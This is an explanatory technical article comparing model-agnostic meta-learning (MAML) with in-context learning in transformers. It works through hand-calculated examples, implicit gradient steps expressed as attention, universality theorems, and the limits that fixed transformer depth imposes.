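# In-context learning and gradient-based meta-learning: what a model must learn when it adapts without gradient updates

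## What are meta-learning, MAML and in-context learning?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a model trains on many small learning problems so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which prepares a model to adapt to a new problem with a few more steps of ordinary training. In in-context learning, a trained model, such as a large language model, learns a task from examples in its input with no further training. MAML and in-context learning can look alike from the outside because both take a few labelled examples and return a prediction.

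### Weights, activations and attention

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. One run of the function from input to prediction is a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. The activations are computed afresh for each input, whereas the weights change only during training.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, which gives the change in the loss if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little way downhill:

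θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L(θ) for its gradient and α for the step size. Ordinary training repeats this step many times.

Most large language models use the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for the purpose. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own activations at every layer. Attention is the operation that carries information from one token to another. In the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it, the network multiplies each token's activations by three learned matrices to get three vectors: an attention query q, a key k and a value v. (The attention query has nothing to do with the query of a task, which is the new input that needs an answer.) The output at a token is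 then a weighted sum of values:

output = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ, where the shares aⱼ = softmax(q · kⱼ / √d)

The dot product q · kⱼ is large when the token's attention query matches the key of token j, and d is the dimension of the key vectors. The softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. In a language model, a mask sets the share of every later token to zero, so a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

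The three matrices are weights and stay fixed after training, while the shares aⱼ are activations that the network recomputes for each text. A transformer with frozen weights can therefore combine the last word of a prompt with different earlier words in different prompts, and in-context learning depends on this ability.

### Tasks and the two loops

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, explain the set-up of meta-learning with photographs of animals. A classifier trained on many cat and dog pictures may separate cats from dogs very well, but its test score doesn't show how well it would separate cats from horses. If there are many species but only ten pictures of each, there is too little data to train a classifier properly for any one pair. However, telling any two species apart requires much the same skills, such as finding the animal in the picture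 and recognising the shape of its ears. Meta-learning treats each pair as one task and trains across the pairs.

A task is one learning problem. The task distribution is the range of tasks, with their frequencies, that supplies the training tasks. Each task has a few labelled task examples, which meta-learning papers call the support set, and at least one query, a new input that the adapted model must answer. Classification tasks are usually described as "N-way, K-shot", meaning N classes with K labelled examples of each. A five-way, one-shot task has five labelled examples in all.

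Learning now happens at two levels. The inner loop adapts the model to one task from its examples. The outer loop trains the model over many tasks. It draws a task, runs the inner loop on the task's examples, measures the loss on queries from the same task, and changes the weights to reduce this loss. Finn and colleagues describe the test error on each sampled task as the training error of the whole process. The final evaluation uses tasks, and typically classes, that the outer loop never drew.

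This only works if the task examples carry information that the weights cannot. If the label "3" meant "horse" in every training task, the outer loop could store that fact in the weights and the network could ignore the examples. Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) prevented this in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* by shuffling the labels from task to task. The network can therefore only guess when a class first appears, and it has to learn which label goes with which picture again in each task.

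### The learner function and MAML's objective

Methods that adapt in very different ways still have the same inputs and output. Wu, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Why In-Context Learning Models are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, use this to write all of them as one learner function g:

prediction = g(query, examples; θ)

The outer loop sets θ. What separates the families of meta-learner is the form of g, meaning how the examples get into the prediction.

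In a gradient-based learner, g takes one or more gradient steps on the loss over the task examples, then runs the updated network on the query. MAML is the best-known example.

In a metric-based learner, g compares the query with each example in a learned feature space and gives the closest examples the most weight. With a learned similarity s and labels yᵢ, one version is g = (1/n) Σᵢ s(xᵢ, query) yᵢ, a kind of trained nearest-neighbour rule. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) describes a metric-based learner that uses the whole support set and treats its examples as unordered. Another version averages the examples of each class into a prototype and compares the query with the prototypes. Finn and colleagues grant that metric-based methods gave some of the best results in few-shot classification, but object that they are hard to extend to other problems such as reinforcement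 learning, where an agent learns from rewards.

In a forward-pass learner, g is the network itself. It takes the examples and query together and outputs the answer, and only its activations change from task to task. Older papers call this a black-box, recurrent or context-based meta-learner. Some designs compress the examples into a single summary vector before they bring in the query, while a transformer keeps all of them available to attention. A metric-based learner also keeps its weights fixed at test time, but a person wrote its comparison rule, whereas the outer loop has to find whatever rule a forward-pass learner follows.

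MAML's objective fits on a line. Let Lᵢ be the loss on task i. One inner gradient step turns the shared weights θ into weights for that task, θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ), and the outer loop looks for the θ that solves

minimise over θ: Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′) = Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ))

The objective is to find the starting weights θ, called the initialisation, from which one gradient step on a new task's examples gives the lowest loss on that task. The inner step and the outer loop use separate samples from the task, so a θ that only lets the network memorise the task examples has a high loss in the outer loop. The sum runs over tasks from the task distribution, and the method extends directly to several inner steps.

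MAML computes the loss at the adapted parameters θᵢ′ but minimises it over the initialisation θ, so the best initialisation can perform poorly on every task before adaptation. Consider a model with a single weight w and step size 0.1, where task A has the loss w² and task B has the loss 4(w − 1)². Ordinary joint training minimises the sum of the two losses and settles at w = 0.8, close to B's optimum because B's loss is steeper. But B's steeper loss also gives larger gradients, so one step removes most of the error on B and little of the error on A. MAML therefore settles closer to A's optimum, at w = 0.2. Its total loss is higher than that of the joint solution before adaptation (2.6 against 0.8) but lower after one step on each task (0.128 against 0.416).

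All three families normally learn θ by gradient descent in the outer loop, so the phrase "learning without gradients" is misleading if it suggests that a forward-pass learner is trained without them. The methods differ at test time, when they are given a new task after training. MAML computes a test-time gradient, which is the gradient of a loss on the new task's examples, and uses it to change the weights, while a forward-pass learner adapts without computing one.

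### In-context learning

In-context learning is forward-pass learning in which the task examples are part of the model's input, usually as text. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. Given "happy -> positive; sad -> negative; blue ->", a language model can answer "negative". Given "green -> cool; yellow -> warm; blue ->", it can answer "cool". The weights and the query are the same in both cases, and "blue" can name a mood or a colour, so only the examples show which task is meant. In the notation above, g(blue, mood examples) and g(blue, colour examples) differ even though θ is the same.

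Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularized the term "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. They tested the model in three conditions without updating its weights. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction, one-shot prompts added one demonstration, and few-shot prompts held as many demonstrations as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot result matched or beat those of fine-tuned models that also answered without looking anything up.

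Such a rise shows that the demonstrations help, but not that the model learns from them as a student does. They may only show the model which of its existing abilities to use. Brown and colleagues saw this problem and defined their terms to leave open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises one from its training.

### From fixed-weight networks to GPT-3

The idea that a network can learn while its weights stay fixed predates MAML by well over a decade. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trace their method to Hochreiter and colleagues (2001), who trained a recurrent network on a series of related problems. A recurrent network reads its input step by step and carries activations forward. At each step, their network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one. After enough training, it improved on new problems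 of the same family even with constant weights.

*Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), a companion paper by the same group, describes experiments on several task families. One consisted of the sixteen Boolean functions of two arguments, such as AND and XOR. Whenever the function changed, the trained network's error jumped and then fell quickly, and the network got the new function right after about ten steps. Its memory cells encoded the sixteen functions as four-digit binary codes, so learning one of these functions amounted to identifying its code. A larger network learned quadratic functions of two variables from about 30 examples, with continuous values in its memory cells. Of the recurrent designs they tried, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has gated cells that can hold a value over many steps, succeeded fully.

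Faster hardware and deeper networks brought the idea back in 2016. Santoro and colleagues gave a network an external memory it could read and write, and trained it on 100,000 episodes of handwritten characters from many alphabets, with five classes in each episode. They then tested it on new characters without further training. It classified 82.8% of characters correctly the second time a class appeared and 98.1% the tenth time. A plain LSTM scored 49.5% and 62.5%, and human participants scored 57.3% and 92.4%.

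Two groups extended this approach to reinforcement learning in 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues described a slow learning algorithm that trains a fast one. The network's weights encode the fast algorithm, and its activations store that algorithm's state on the current task. Both groups used bandit problems, in which a player has to find the best of several slot machines with unknown odds. Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 two-machine problems, then set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new ones. It beat two standard hand-designed strategies, but not the Gittins index, which is optimal for that setting. When they removed the reward from the network's input, performance fell to chance, as expected if the network adapted entirely through its activations.

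Duan and colleagues found that the outer loop, which trained their network by reinforcement learning, limited its performance. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 on average, while the Gittins index earned 463.7. The same architecture closed the gap when they trained it to imitate the Gittins strategy, so it could represent a better learner than the one reinforcement learning had found.

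Wang and colleagues also stressed that the learning procedure that runs in the activations can differ starkly from the one that trained the weights. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of compositionality in language and neural networks, likewise says that the inner loop of in-context learning may have its own learning rate and updating procedure, and biases that the outer loop lacks.

MAML appeared in 2017, partly as an alternative to these recurrent learners. Finn and colleagues kept plain gradient descent for the inner loop and learned only the starting point, which adds no weights and works with any network that gradient descent can train. In their experiments, MAML beat the recurrent approach on few-shot classification. In 2020, Brown and colleagues placed GPT-3 in the same line of work as the recurrent learners. They described its pretraining, the long first phase in which a language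 model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, as an outer loop, and in-context learning as the inner loop. They named RL² as the earlier method closest in structure and noted a resemblance to the 2001 work.

One weakness of the comparison is that pretraining text isn't divided into tasks. In the character and bandit experiments, researchers chose the task distribution, drew each task from it and decided where one task ended and the next began. GPT-3 trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, with several short documents packed into one sequence where necessary, and the loss covered the prediction of each next token. Brown and colleagues described only sub-tasks that sometimes repeat within a sequence and a broad distribution of tasks "implicitly contained in predicting the text itself". Nobody can list or count those tasks, so it is far harder to establish that a prompt poses a new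 task to GPT-3 than that a bandit is new to RL². Pretraining also didn't reward adaptation as such, because adapting to earlier text lowered the loss only where that text helped to predict what came next.

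## What changes in the model when each method meets a new task?

Both adaptations are simple enough to calculate by hand if every task is a line through the origin, y = wx, and only the slope w differs between tasks. The model has the same form, with a single weight that training has set to 2. This is the best initialisation if the training slopes average 2 and all tasks share the same inputs. The new task has slope 3. The model gets two examples from it, (1, 3) and (2, 6), and then the query x = 4, for which the right answer is 12. Without adaptation, it would predict 2 × 4 = 8.

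### One gradient step on the example

MAML needs a loss on the task examples. With the squared error, halved and averaged over the n examples, the loss is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

For the two examples this comes to 1.25(w − 3)², and its gradient is 2.5(w − 3). At w = 2 the gradient is −2.5, so one step of size 0.2 gives

w′ = 2 − 0.2 × (−2.5) = 2.5

The adapted model outputs 2.5 × 4 = 10. A second step moves the weight to 2.75 and the output to 11, and a third moves them to 2.875 and 11.5.

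Each step halves the distance to 3, because it multiplies that distance by 1 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. The 2.5 is the second derivative of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves. (The adapted weight is also 2.5, but only by coincidence.) A step size of 0.4 would have reached 3 in one step, and any step size above 0.8 would move the weight further from 3 with every step. The step size therefore has to be chosen carefully or learned by the outer loop, which Finn and colleagues allow.

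### The same answer with no weight changed

The adapted prediction w′x can also be multiplied out. With w₀ for the starting weight and α for the step size, it becomes

w′x = w₀x + (α/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀xᵢ) xᵢ x

The first term is the unadapted prediction, 8. The brackets hold the errors that the starting weight makes on the two examples, 3 − 2 = 1 and 6 − 4 = 2. Each error has a coefficient (α/n)xᵢx, which is 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4 for the first example and 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8 for the second. The sum is

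8 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 10

A network can compute this in one forward pass from the examples and the query, while the starting weight stays at 2. The move from 2 to 2.5 is then an implicit weight update, a weight change that would have had the same effect on the output but is never made.

The sum has the form of attention, with the new input as the query, the example inputs as the keys and the errors as the values. The only difference from standard transformer attention is that the weights 0.4 and 0.8 are the raw products, with no softmax to make them add up to 1. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) show that this holds for any linear layer trained by gradient descent. The layer's output equals the output of its initial weights plus unnormalised attention over every training input, with the training error signals as the values. They trace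 the mathematics to the 1960s. An example therefore affects the answer only to the extent that its input overlaps with the query. If the query is orthogonal to all the training inputs, the layer's output is the same as before training.

This also applies to the last layer of a real few-shot classifier. *Continuous-Time Meta-Learning with Forward Mode Differentiation* (Deleu, Kanaa and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that this layer's gradient is a sum with one term per example, which is the error in the predicted class probabilities multiplied by the example's features. For deeper layers, the error signals come from backpropagation, which passes errors backwards through the network, so they would be harder to produce in a forward pass.

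The algebra shows that a forward pass can match a gradient step. It does not show which attention matrices would perform the step, or whether trained transformers contain them. For lines without noise, a network that divided 3 by 1 and output 12 would have a lower loss than one that output 10, so the outer loop would favour it.

A forward pass that does reproduce the step needs both the starting weight, 2, and the step size, 0.2. In MAML, the starting weight is one of the model's weights, and the step size is a setting in the program that runs the inner loop. A forward-pass learner has no such program, so its trained weights must hold both numbers and the rule for combining them with the examples. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) trained small attention networks on linear regression tasks and found that training had set a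 step size implicitly. They couldn't read the implied linear model's starting weights directly from the network's weights.

A layer's weights can even encode the number of examples. The coefficient 0.1 is the step size 0.2 divided by two examples. If a layer always uses 0.1, entering the same two examples twice doubles the correction and gives 12, and entering them three times gives 14. MAML averages the loss over the examples, so its answer stays at 10 when they are repeated.

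A second step needs new errors, which von Oswald and colleagues obtain by changing the labels while the weight stays fixed. The first step would have raised the predictions for the two examples by 0.5 and 1, so the network subtracts these amounts from the labels 3 and 6, leaving 2.5 and 5. With the weight still at 2, the errors are now 0.5 and 1, the same errors that a weight of 2.5 makes on the original labels. A second layer can repeat the weighted sum with these errors and add 1 to the prediction, which gives 11. In this construction, each further gradient step needs another layer.

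### How MAML trains the starting weights

The outer loop repeats the adaptation on many training tasks and computes how a different initialisation would have changed each result. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) applies this method to randomly drawn functions.

Suppose the line with slope 3 had been one of the training tasks, so that the outer loop had the query's label, 12. The halved squared error on the query is ½(4w′ − 12)². Its derivative with respect to the adapted weight, at w′ = 2.5, is 4 × (10 − 12) = −8. The outer loop can change only the starting weight w, and raising w raises w′ by half as much, because the inner step halves the distance to 3. The outer gradient is therefore 0.5 × (−8) = −4. With an outer step size of 0.01, w would move from 2 to 2.04.

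For a network with many weights, the factor 0.5 becomes a matrix:

outer gradient = (I − αH) ∇L_query(θ′)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the task examples, taken at the initialisation θ. Finn and colleagues call the computation "a gradient through a gradient". For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, but the software computes only its product with one vector, which takes an extra backward pass.

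With several inner steps, the outer gradient has one factor of this kind for each step, as Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) show in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*. In the line example, three steps give 0.5³ = 0.125 and ten give about 0.001. After ten steps the adapted weight is almost 3 wherever it started, so the outer gradient gives little information about how to change the starting point. In *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019) identify this fading influence as one obstacle to long inner loops. Memory is another, since the software has to store the whole path of the inner loop to differentiate through it. In their test with a four-layer image network, about 16 inner steps filled the 12 gigabytes of memory on a graphics processor.

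First-order MAML leaves out the matrix and applies the gradient at the adapted weights directly to the initialisation. In the line example, it uses a gradient of −8 where full MAML uses −4. With one weight and one task, this only lengthens the outer step, but with several tasks it can change where training ends up. In the earlier example with tasks A and B, full MAML settled at w = 0.2 and joint training at 0.8, while first-order MAML settles at 0.5. Its total loss after one inner step is 0.2, compared with 0.128 for full MAML and 0.416 for joint training, so it keeps three quarters of full MAML's advantage over joint training.

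Finn and colleagues found that MAML lost almost no accuracy when they omitted second derivatives on MiniImagenet, an image benchmark with 64 training classes and 24 test classes. In five-way tasks, full MAML scored 48.70% with one example per class and 63.11% with five. The first-order version scored 48.07% and 63.15%, and it sped up the network computation by roughly a third. They suggested, as a partial explanation, that networks like theirs are locally almost linear, so their second derivatives are often close to zero. But if all the second derivatives of the loss were zero, the inner step would not change the gradient, and MAML would reduce to joint training.

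Nichol and colleagues have a more convincing account. They expand the outer gradients of both versions for small step sizes. For a single inner step, the averages over tasks and batches of data are

full MAML: G − 2αC

first-order MAML: G − αC

G is the gradient for joint training, so moving against it lowers the average loss before adaptation. The second term, which contains C, speeds up adaptation by moving the initialisation to where gradients from different batches of the same task agree more, so that a step on one batch also helps on another. Although C contains second derivatives, the first-order version keeps half of this term because it still computes the gradient at the adapted weights.

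The first-order version of MAML can be less accurate than the full version. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, Rajeswaran and colleagues report 95.8% accuracy for full MAML and 89.4% for the first-order version when the task has 20 classes and one example of each. With five classes, the scores are much closer, at 98.7% and 98.3%. They took the two versions' scores from different papers, so some of the larger gap may come from differences in implementation.

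Other methods shorten or avoid the path. Nichol and colleagues' Reptile takes several ordinary gradient steps on a task, then moves the initialisation part of the way towards the resulting weights. After three steps in the line example, it would move the initialisation from 2 towards 2.875. Rajeswaran and colleagues penalise movement away from the initialisation by (λ/2)(w − w₀)² and solve the penalised problem. With λ = 2.5, the solution in the line example is again 2.5, and its derivative with respect to the starting weight is 1/(1 + 2.5/λ) = 0.5. This derivative depends only on the curvature at the end point, so the software need not store the path, and memory use stays constant however many steps it takes. On the 20-class, one-example Omniglot tasks, two versions of this method scored 94.5% and 96.2%.

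A forward-pass learner doesn't need to differentiate through a separate optimisation, because the inner step is part of its forward pass. If a network computes the weighted sum of errors directly, ordinary backpropagation from the query loss gives a gradient of −4 for the stored starting value of 2. This matches MAML's outer gradient because the two compute the same function. Backpropagation also gives a gradient for the stored coefficient of 0.1, which leads the outer loop to raise it.

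In the line example, the model has only one weight, so its initialisation can only be a good first guess. In a larger network, the initialisation can also provide useful internal features. Nichol and colleagues describe sine-wave tasks with random height and phase. The waves average to zero at every input, so joint training can do no better than a network that always outputs zero. The initialisations that MAML and Reptile find also output roughly zero, but their internal features let the network fit a new wave closely from ten points in 32 gradient steps. In their own sine-wave tasks, Finn and colleagues found that when all the examples lay in one half of the input range, the adapted network could still predict the wave in the other half.

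### The two adaptations compared

The table takes MAML in its basic form and in-context learning in an ordinary transformer.

| | MAML | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Weights (2 becomes 2.5) | Activations (the weight stays at 2) |
| What persists after the task | The adapted weights, until someone discards them | Nothing, once the examples leave the input |
| Who wrote the update rule | A person chose gradient descent, and training chose the start | Training produced it |
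| Loss at test time | Needed | Not needed |
| Order of the examples | No effect if every step uses all of them | Can change the answer |
| Cost of adapting | At least one forward and backward pass over the examples | One forward pass over the examples |
| Cost of each later query | A forward pass over the query alone | A forward pass that also attends to the examples |
| More steps on request | Yes | No direct control |

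MAML's adapted weights persist only if someone chooses to keep them. In the standard test procedure that Hoppmann and Scholz describe, every test task starts again from the same initialisation. Restarting matters because training prepared only that point for adaptation. If the next task has slope 1 and the same inputs, one step from the initial weight of 2 reaches 1.5, while one step from the previous task's adapted weight of 2.5 reaches only 1.75. Keeping an adapted model for each task also means storing a separate copy of every weight that changed, whereas one frozen transformer can serve many prompts at once.

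In RL², activations carry over from one episode to the next within a task and reset when a new task begins (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They can change after every action. Basic MAML must collect complete episodes before computing an update, so it can't adjust partway through the first one.

The first and third rows of the table needn't go together. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) puts both methods into one scheme with two other families, learned optimisers and hypernetworks. A hypernetwork takes the examples as input and outputs weights directly, so a model can get new weights for a task without computing gradients at test time. A learned optimiser does compute gradients on the new task, but passes them to a trained network that determines how to change the weights. How much of the update rule a person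 wrote is therefore a matter of degree. Beck and colleagues likewise describe relatives of MAML in which training also sets the step size or a matrix that reshapes the gradient.

MAML needs a loss to adapt, which limits where it can be used. Finn and colleagues make the loss part of the definition of a task, and in reinforcement learning it comes from rewards. Beck and colleagues note that rewards may be impractical to measure after deployment, for instance because they need expensive sensors, and that some learners therefore have an inner loop that doesn't use them. *CoRMA* (2026) describes a robot controller for assembly work that adapts from its history of forces, body-position readings and actions, without gradient updates. Its supervision came from contact labels that a simulator supplied during training. A MAML user can, however, replace the loss at test time by changing a line of code,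 although the initialisation will still suit the old loss. In the forward-pass version of the line example, by contrast, the squared error is built into the trained computation.

Gradient descent on the whole set of examples adds up their contributions, so their order makes no difference. The weighted sum of errors computed in the forward pass also stays the same when its stored pairs are shuffled, as Irie and colleagues point out. Order matters in a language model because the model also receives information about position and its mask stops earlier examples from drawing on later ones.

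Training can greatly reduce this sensitivity to the order of examples. In *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021) trained language models on many tasks to predict a query's label from the examples before it in the prompt. On a collection of yes-or-no text classification tasks, reordering the examples changed the scores of two untuned GPT-2 models, with variances of 9.26 and 8.84 (a standard deviation of about three points). After tuning, the variances were 1.41 and 1.58. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models became less sensitive because they had encountered many different orders in training.

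The two methods differ in when the computation happens. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* describes MAML-type methods as effective but computationally demanding, and much of that computation comes from the outer gradient. At test time, MAML runs its backward passes once per task. The adapted weight of 2.5 then replaces the two examples, and it would still be a single number if there had been a million. A forward-pass learner that keeps its examples available has to store more as their number grows, and it has to consult them for every query. In a language model, the mask helps a little because the activations at the examples don't depend on a query that comes after them, so the software can reuse them for the next query. Mittal and colleagues see a trade-off, because examples can carry richer information about a task than gradients do, but conditioning on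 them becomes computationally demanding when the set is large.

MAML also requires its user to choose settings such as the step size and the number of steps, and a task with five labelled examples has few to spare for tuning them. Chen and colleagues list the lack of such settings as an advantage of in-context learning. In their five-example tests, in-context tuning beat a first-order version of MAML on every model they tried, scoring 69.8 against 63.9 with GPT-2 Large on the text classification tasks. Test-time gradients are not a good explanation for the difference, because the same model scored 69.4 when they trained it to follow task instructions and then fine-tuned it on the five examples by gradient descent.

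Being able to choose the number of gradient steps is useful. Finn and colleagues trained their sine-wave network for the best result after one gradient step, but its error kept falling when they took more, and it didn't overfit the few examples. In the line example, a user who isn't satisfied with 10 can run the inner loop twice more and get 11.5. A transformer's inner loop has no such setting, because its number of layers was fixed before training. Von Oswald and colleagues extended it in a very small case. They trained a single attention layer without softmax to make one prediction, then applied the same layer repeatedly, multiplying each update by 0.75. The loss kept falling exactly as it did for gradient descent with the same scaling. Someone using an ordinary language model can add examples or ask for written intermediate steps, but can't ask for another gradient step on the examples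 already in the prompt.

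## Can each method carry out any learning procedure?

In the line example, dividing a label by its input gave a better answer than one gradient step. MAML's outer loop learns only the starting weights and, in some versions, the step size, so it can't switch to division. The outer loop of a forward-pass learner can learn the whole procedure, so MAML looks more limited.

*Meta-Learning and Universality* (Finn and Levine, 2017) defines a learner as universal if it can approximate any function of the task examples and the query as closely as one likes. Forward-pass learners are universal because they take the examples as part of their input, and a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. This classical result doesn't cover MAML, where the examples affect the answer only through a gradient. Finn and Levine proved that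 a deep enough network can still approximate any learning procedure after a single gradient step, provided the procedure ignores the order of the examples.

### How one gradient step can store an example

A single gradient step is very limited in how it can change a weight matrix. For one example, the gradient is the outer product of two vectors, the error signal passed back to the layer and the layer's input activations. This product has rank one, meaning its rows are all multiples of a single row. With K examples, the change has rank at most K, however large the matrix is.

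Finn and Levine get around this with a chain of N linear layers. The chain multiplies N matrices together, so before adaptation it is equivalent to a single matrix. But a gradient step changes every matrix in the chain, and for a small step size the product changes by N rank-one terms per example. Ordinary networks put a nonlinearity after each layer, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The ReLU doesn't change non-negative values, so a deep ReLU network can contain such a chain if all the values in the chain are non-negative.

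The weights keep the input and the label apart. An input channel carries features of the example forward. A label channel is empty on the way forward and carries the error signal, which contains the label, on the way back. The gradient multiplies the forward and backward signals, so the step writes input and label into the weights together. When the query x* then passes through the adapted chain, the label channel holds

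z = −α Σᵢ Aᵢ e(y) kᵢ(x, x*)

Here x is the example's input, e(y) is the error signal, kᵢ is a number that measures how well x and x* match at layer i, and Aᵢ is a matrix set by the starting weights. The correction in the line example had the same form, with only one such number, the product of x and x*.

With enough layers, the sum can work as a lookup table. Finn and Levine divide the possible inputs into small cells and reserve one layer for each pair of cells. The measure kᵢ is 1 if the example's input lies in one cell of the pair and the query in the other, and 0 otherwise. The matrix Aᵢ copies the label into a slot for that pair. The position of the filled slot gives the example's input and the query, and its content gives the label. Another network on top takes all three as input and can compute any answer from them, including a division.

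The table only works if the network can tell the example from the query, and kᵢ would normally come out the same if the two swapped places. Finn and Levine therefore add a trainable input that starts at zero. The gradient step makes it nonzero, and from then on the network encodes its inputs differently. With several examples, the gradient adds up their entries in the table, which preserves everything except their order. (If the labels are continuous, no two examples may share an input.)

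This proof uses the gradient step in an unusual way, to pass the example to the network on top. Before the step, the network outputs zero for every input. Finn and Levine point out that the construction works even when the gradient points in the wrong direction. The starting weights contain the procedure that answers the query, as they would in a forward-pass learner.

### Conditions of the theorem

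The proof needs a loss whose gradient reveals the label. With squared error, the gradient at a prediction of zero is −y, which gives the label. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient is negative for the correct class and positive for all the others. Absolute error fails because its gradient is always +1 or −1, so the labels 3 and 6 in the line example would produce the same gradient. Finn and Levine also rule out the hinge loss, another loss for classifiers, because its gradient takes only a few fixed values. The sign would be enough, however, for a label that can only be +1 or −1. Learned optimisers that receive gradients instead of labels lose the same information. A forward-pass learner receives the label itself, so it doesn't depend on the choice of loss in this way.

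Ignoring the order of the examples loses no information if they are independent draws from one task. Where order matters, a designer could add each example's position to its input.

The number of layers is a more serious problem. If a hundred cells cover the possible inputs, the table needs 100 × 100 = 10,000 layers. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so an exact table for them would need about 10⁴⁷² layers. Finn and Levine call this part of the proof "simple though inefficient" and expect a far smaller network to be enough.

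They also tested whether MAML needs more depth in practice than the tasks require. Each task was a cubic polynomial with random coefficients between −1 and 1, and the network took one gradient step on 40 examples. They compared networks of about 40,000 weights that had one to five hidden layers. As a control, they trained ordinary networks that received the polynomial's coefficients as input and so had nothing to infer from examples. Adding hidden layers beyond the first didn't help the control networks, but MAML did better with more depth.

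The one-layer network in this comparison was smaller than the others. A one-layer network with 40,000 weights performed poorly, so Finn and Levine used one with 250 hidden units, which has only a few thousand weights. Size as well as depth could therefore explain the difference between the one-layer and two-layer results, and only the networks with two to five layers can be compared fairly.

### Transformers that imitate other learners

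Wu and colleagues prove a result in the opposite direction. Their Theorem 2.1 states that for any gradient-based, metric-based or amortised learner, with any setting of its weights, some transformer with a finite number of layers computes the same learner function. An amortised learner compresses the examples into a single summary vector.

The proof builds the transformer layer by layer. Each class label is a vector with a single 1, which lets attention pick out the examples of one class. The feedforward part of each layer, which acts on one token at a time, can approximate any function of that token. A learner that weights each label by the overlap between its example and the query needs one layer, and an amortised learner needs three. A learner that compares the query with the average of each class needs 3C − 1 layers for C classes, or 14 for five classes. For each class, one layer subtracts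 the average from the query, the next computes and stores the distance, and a third restores the query for the next class.

Theorem 2.1 covers only classification with a finite number of classes, uses a simpler normalisation in place of the softmax, and leaves out information about position. For gradient-based learners, Wu and colleagues rely on earlier proofs. The theorem covers only three families of learner, so it is narrower than Finn and Levine's result, which covers every order-independent procedure.

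### What an existence proof leaves out

Both theorems show only that suitable weights exist, which can be a weak guarantee. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) shows that even transformers with random layers are universal approximators, given a suitable prompt. Because that result holds for random layers, it can't explain what training adds.

Training may also fail to find a solution that the model can represent. *Inside the Loop* (2026) shows this with looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times. An ordinary transformer of the same depth can compute everything a looped one can, because its layers could hold repeated copies of the same weights. The task was to follow a permutation for several hops: if 1 leads to 4 and 4 leads to 2, two hops from 1 end at 2. Under identical training, the looped models solved the task,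 while ordinary models with eight times as many weights failed. The ordinary models found the solution only with a lower learning rate or with extra supervision of their intermediate layers.

### The limit that fixed depth sets

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long its input is. This limit applies to a single design whose size grows only moderately as the input grows. It is consistent with the universality theorems, because they allow a different and possibly enormous network for each input size.

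Transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input length, where some gates take a majority vote over their inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) explains that, under standard conjectures, TC⁰ excludes some simple problems, such as tracking an object's state through a long series of changes or deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. Making the network wider doesn't help unless the width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length.

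A learner that must refine an estimate in many dependent steps may face the same limit. MAML's depth is also fixed for a given number of inner steps, but the user can run more steps at test time.

### Looped layers

Looping gives a transformer a similar option. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that both problems become solvable if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length. To find paths in a graph, the network starts with the direct connections and joins pairs of them into paths of up to two steps, then four, then eight. Each loop doubles the distance covered, so seven loops are enough for a graph with 128 points.

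The result also applies to ordinary transformers, because unrolling a looped network to a fixed depth produces one. By their calculation, 32 layers are enough for graphs with 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for graphs with 2.1 billion. But the construction needs blank tokens as working space, as many as the cube of the number of points, or about two million for the smaller graph and 10²⁸ for the larger. A model would therefore run out of working space long before it ran out of layers.

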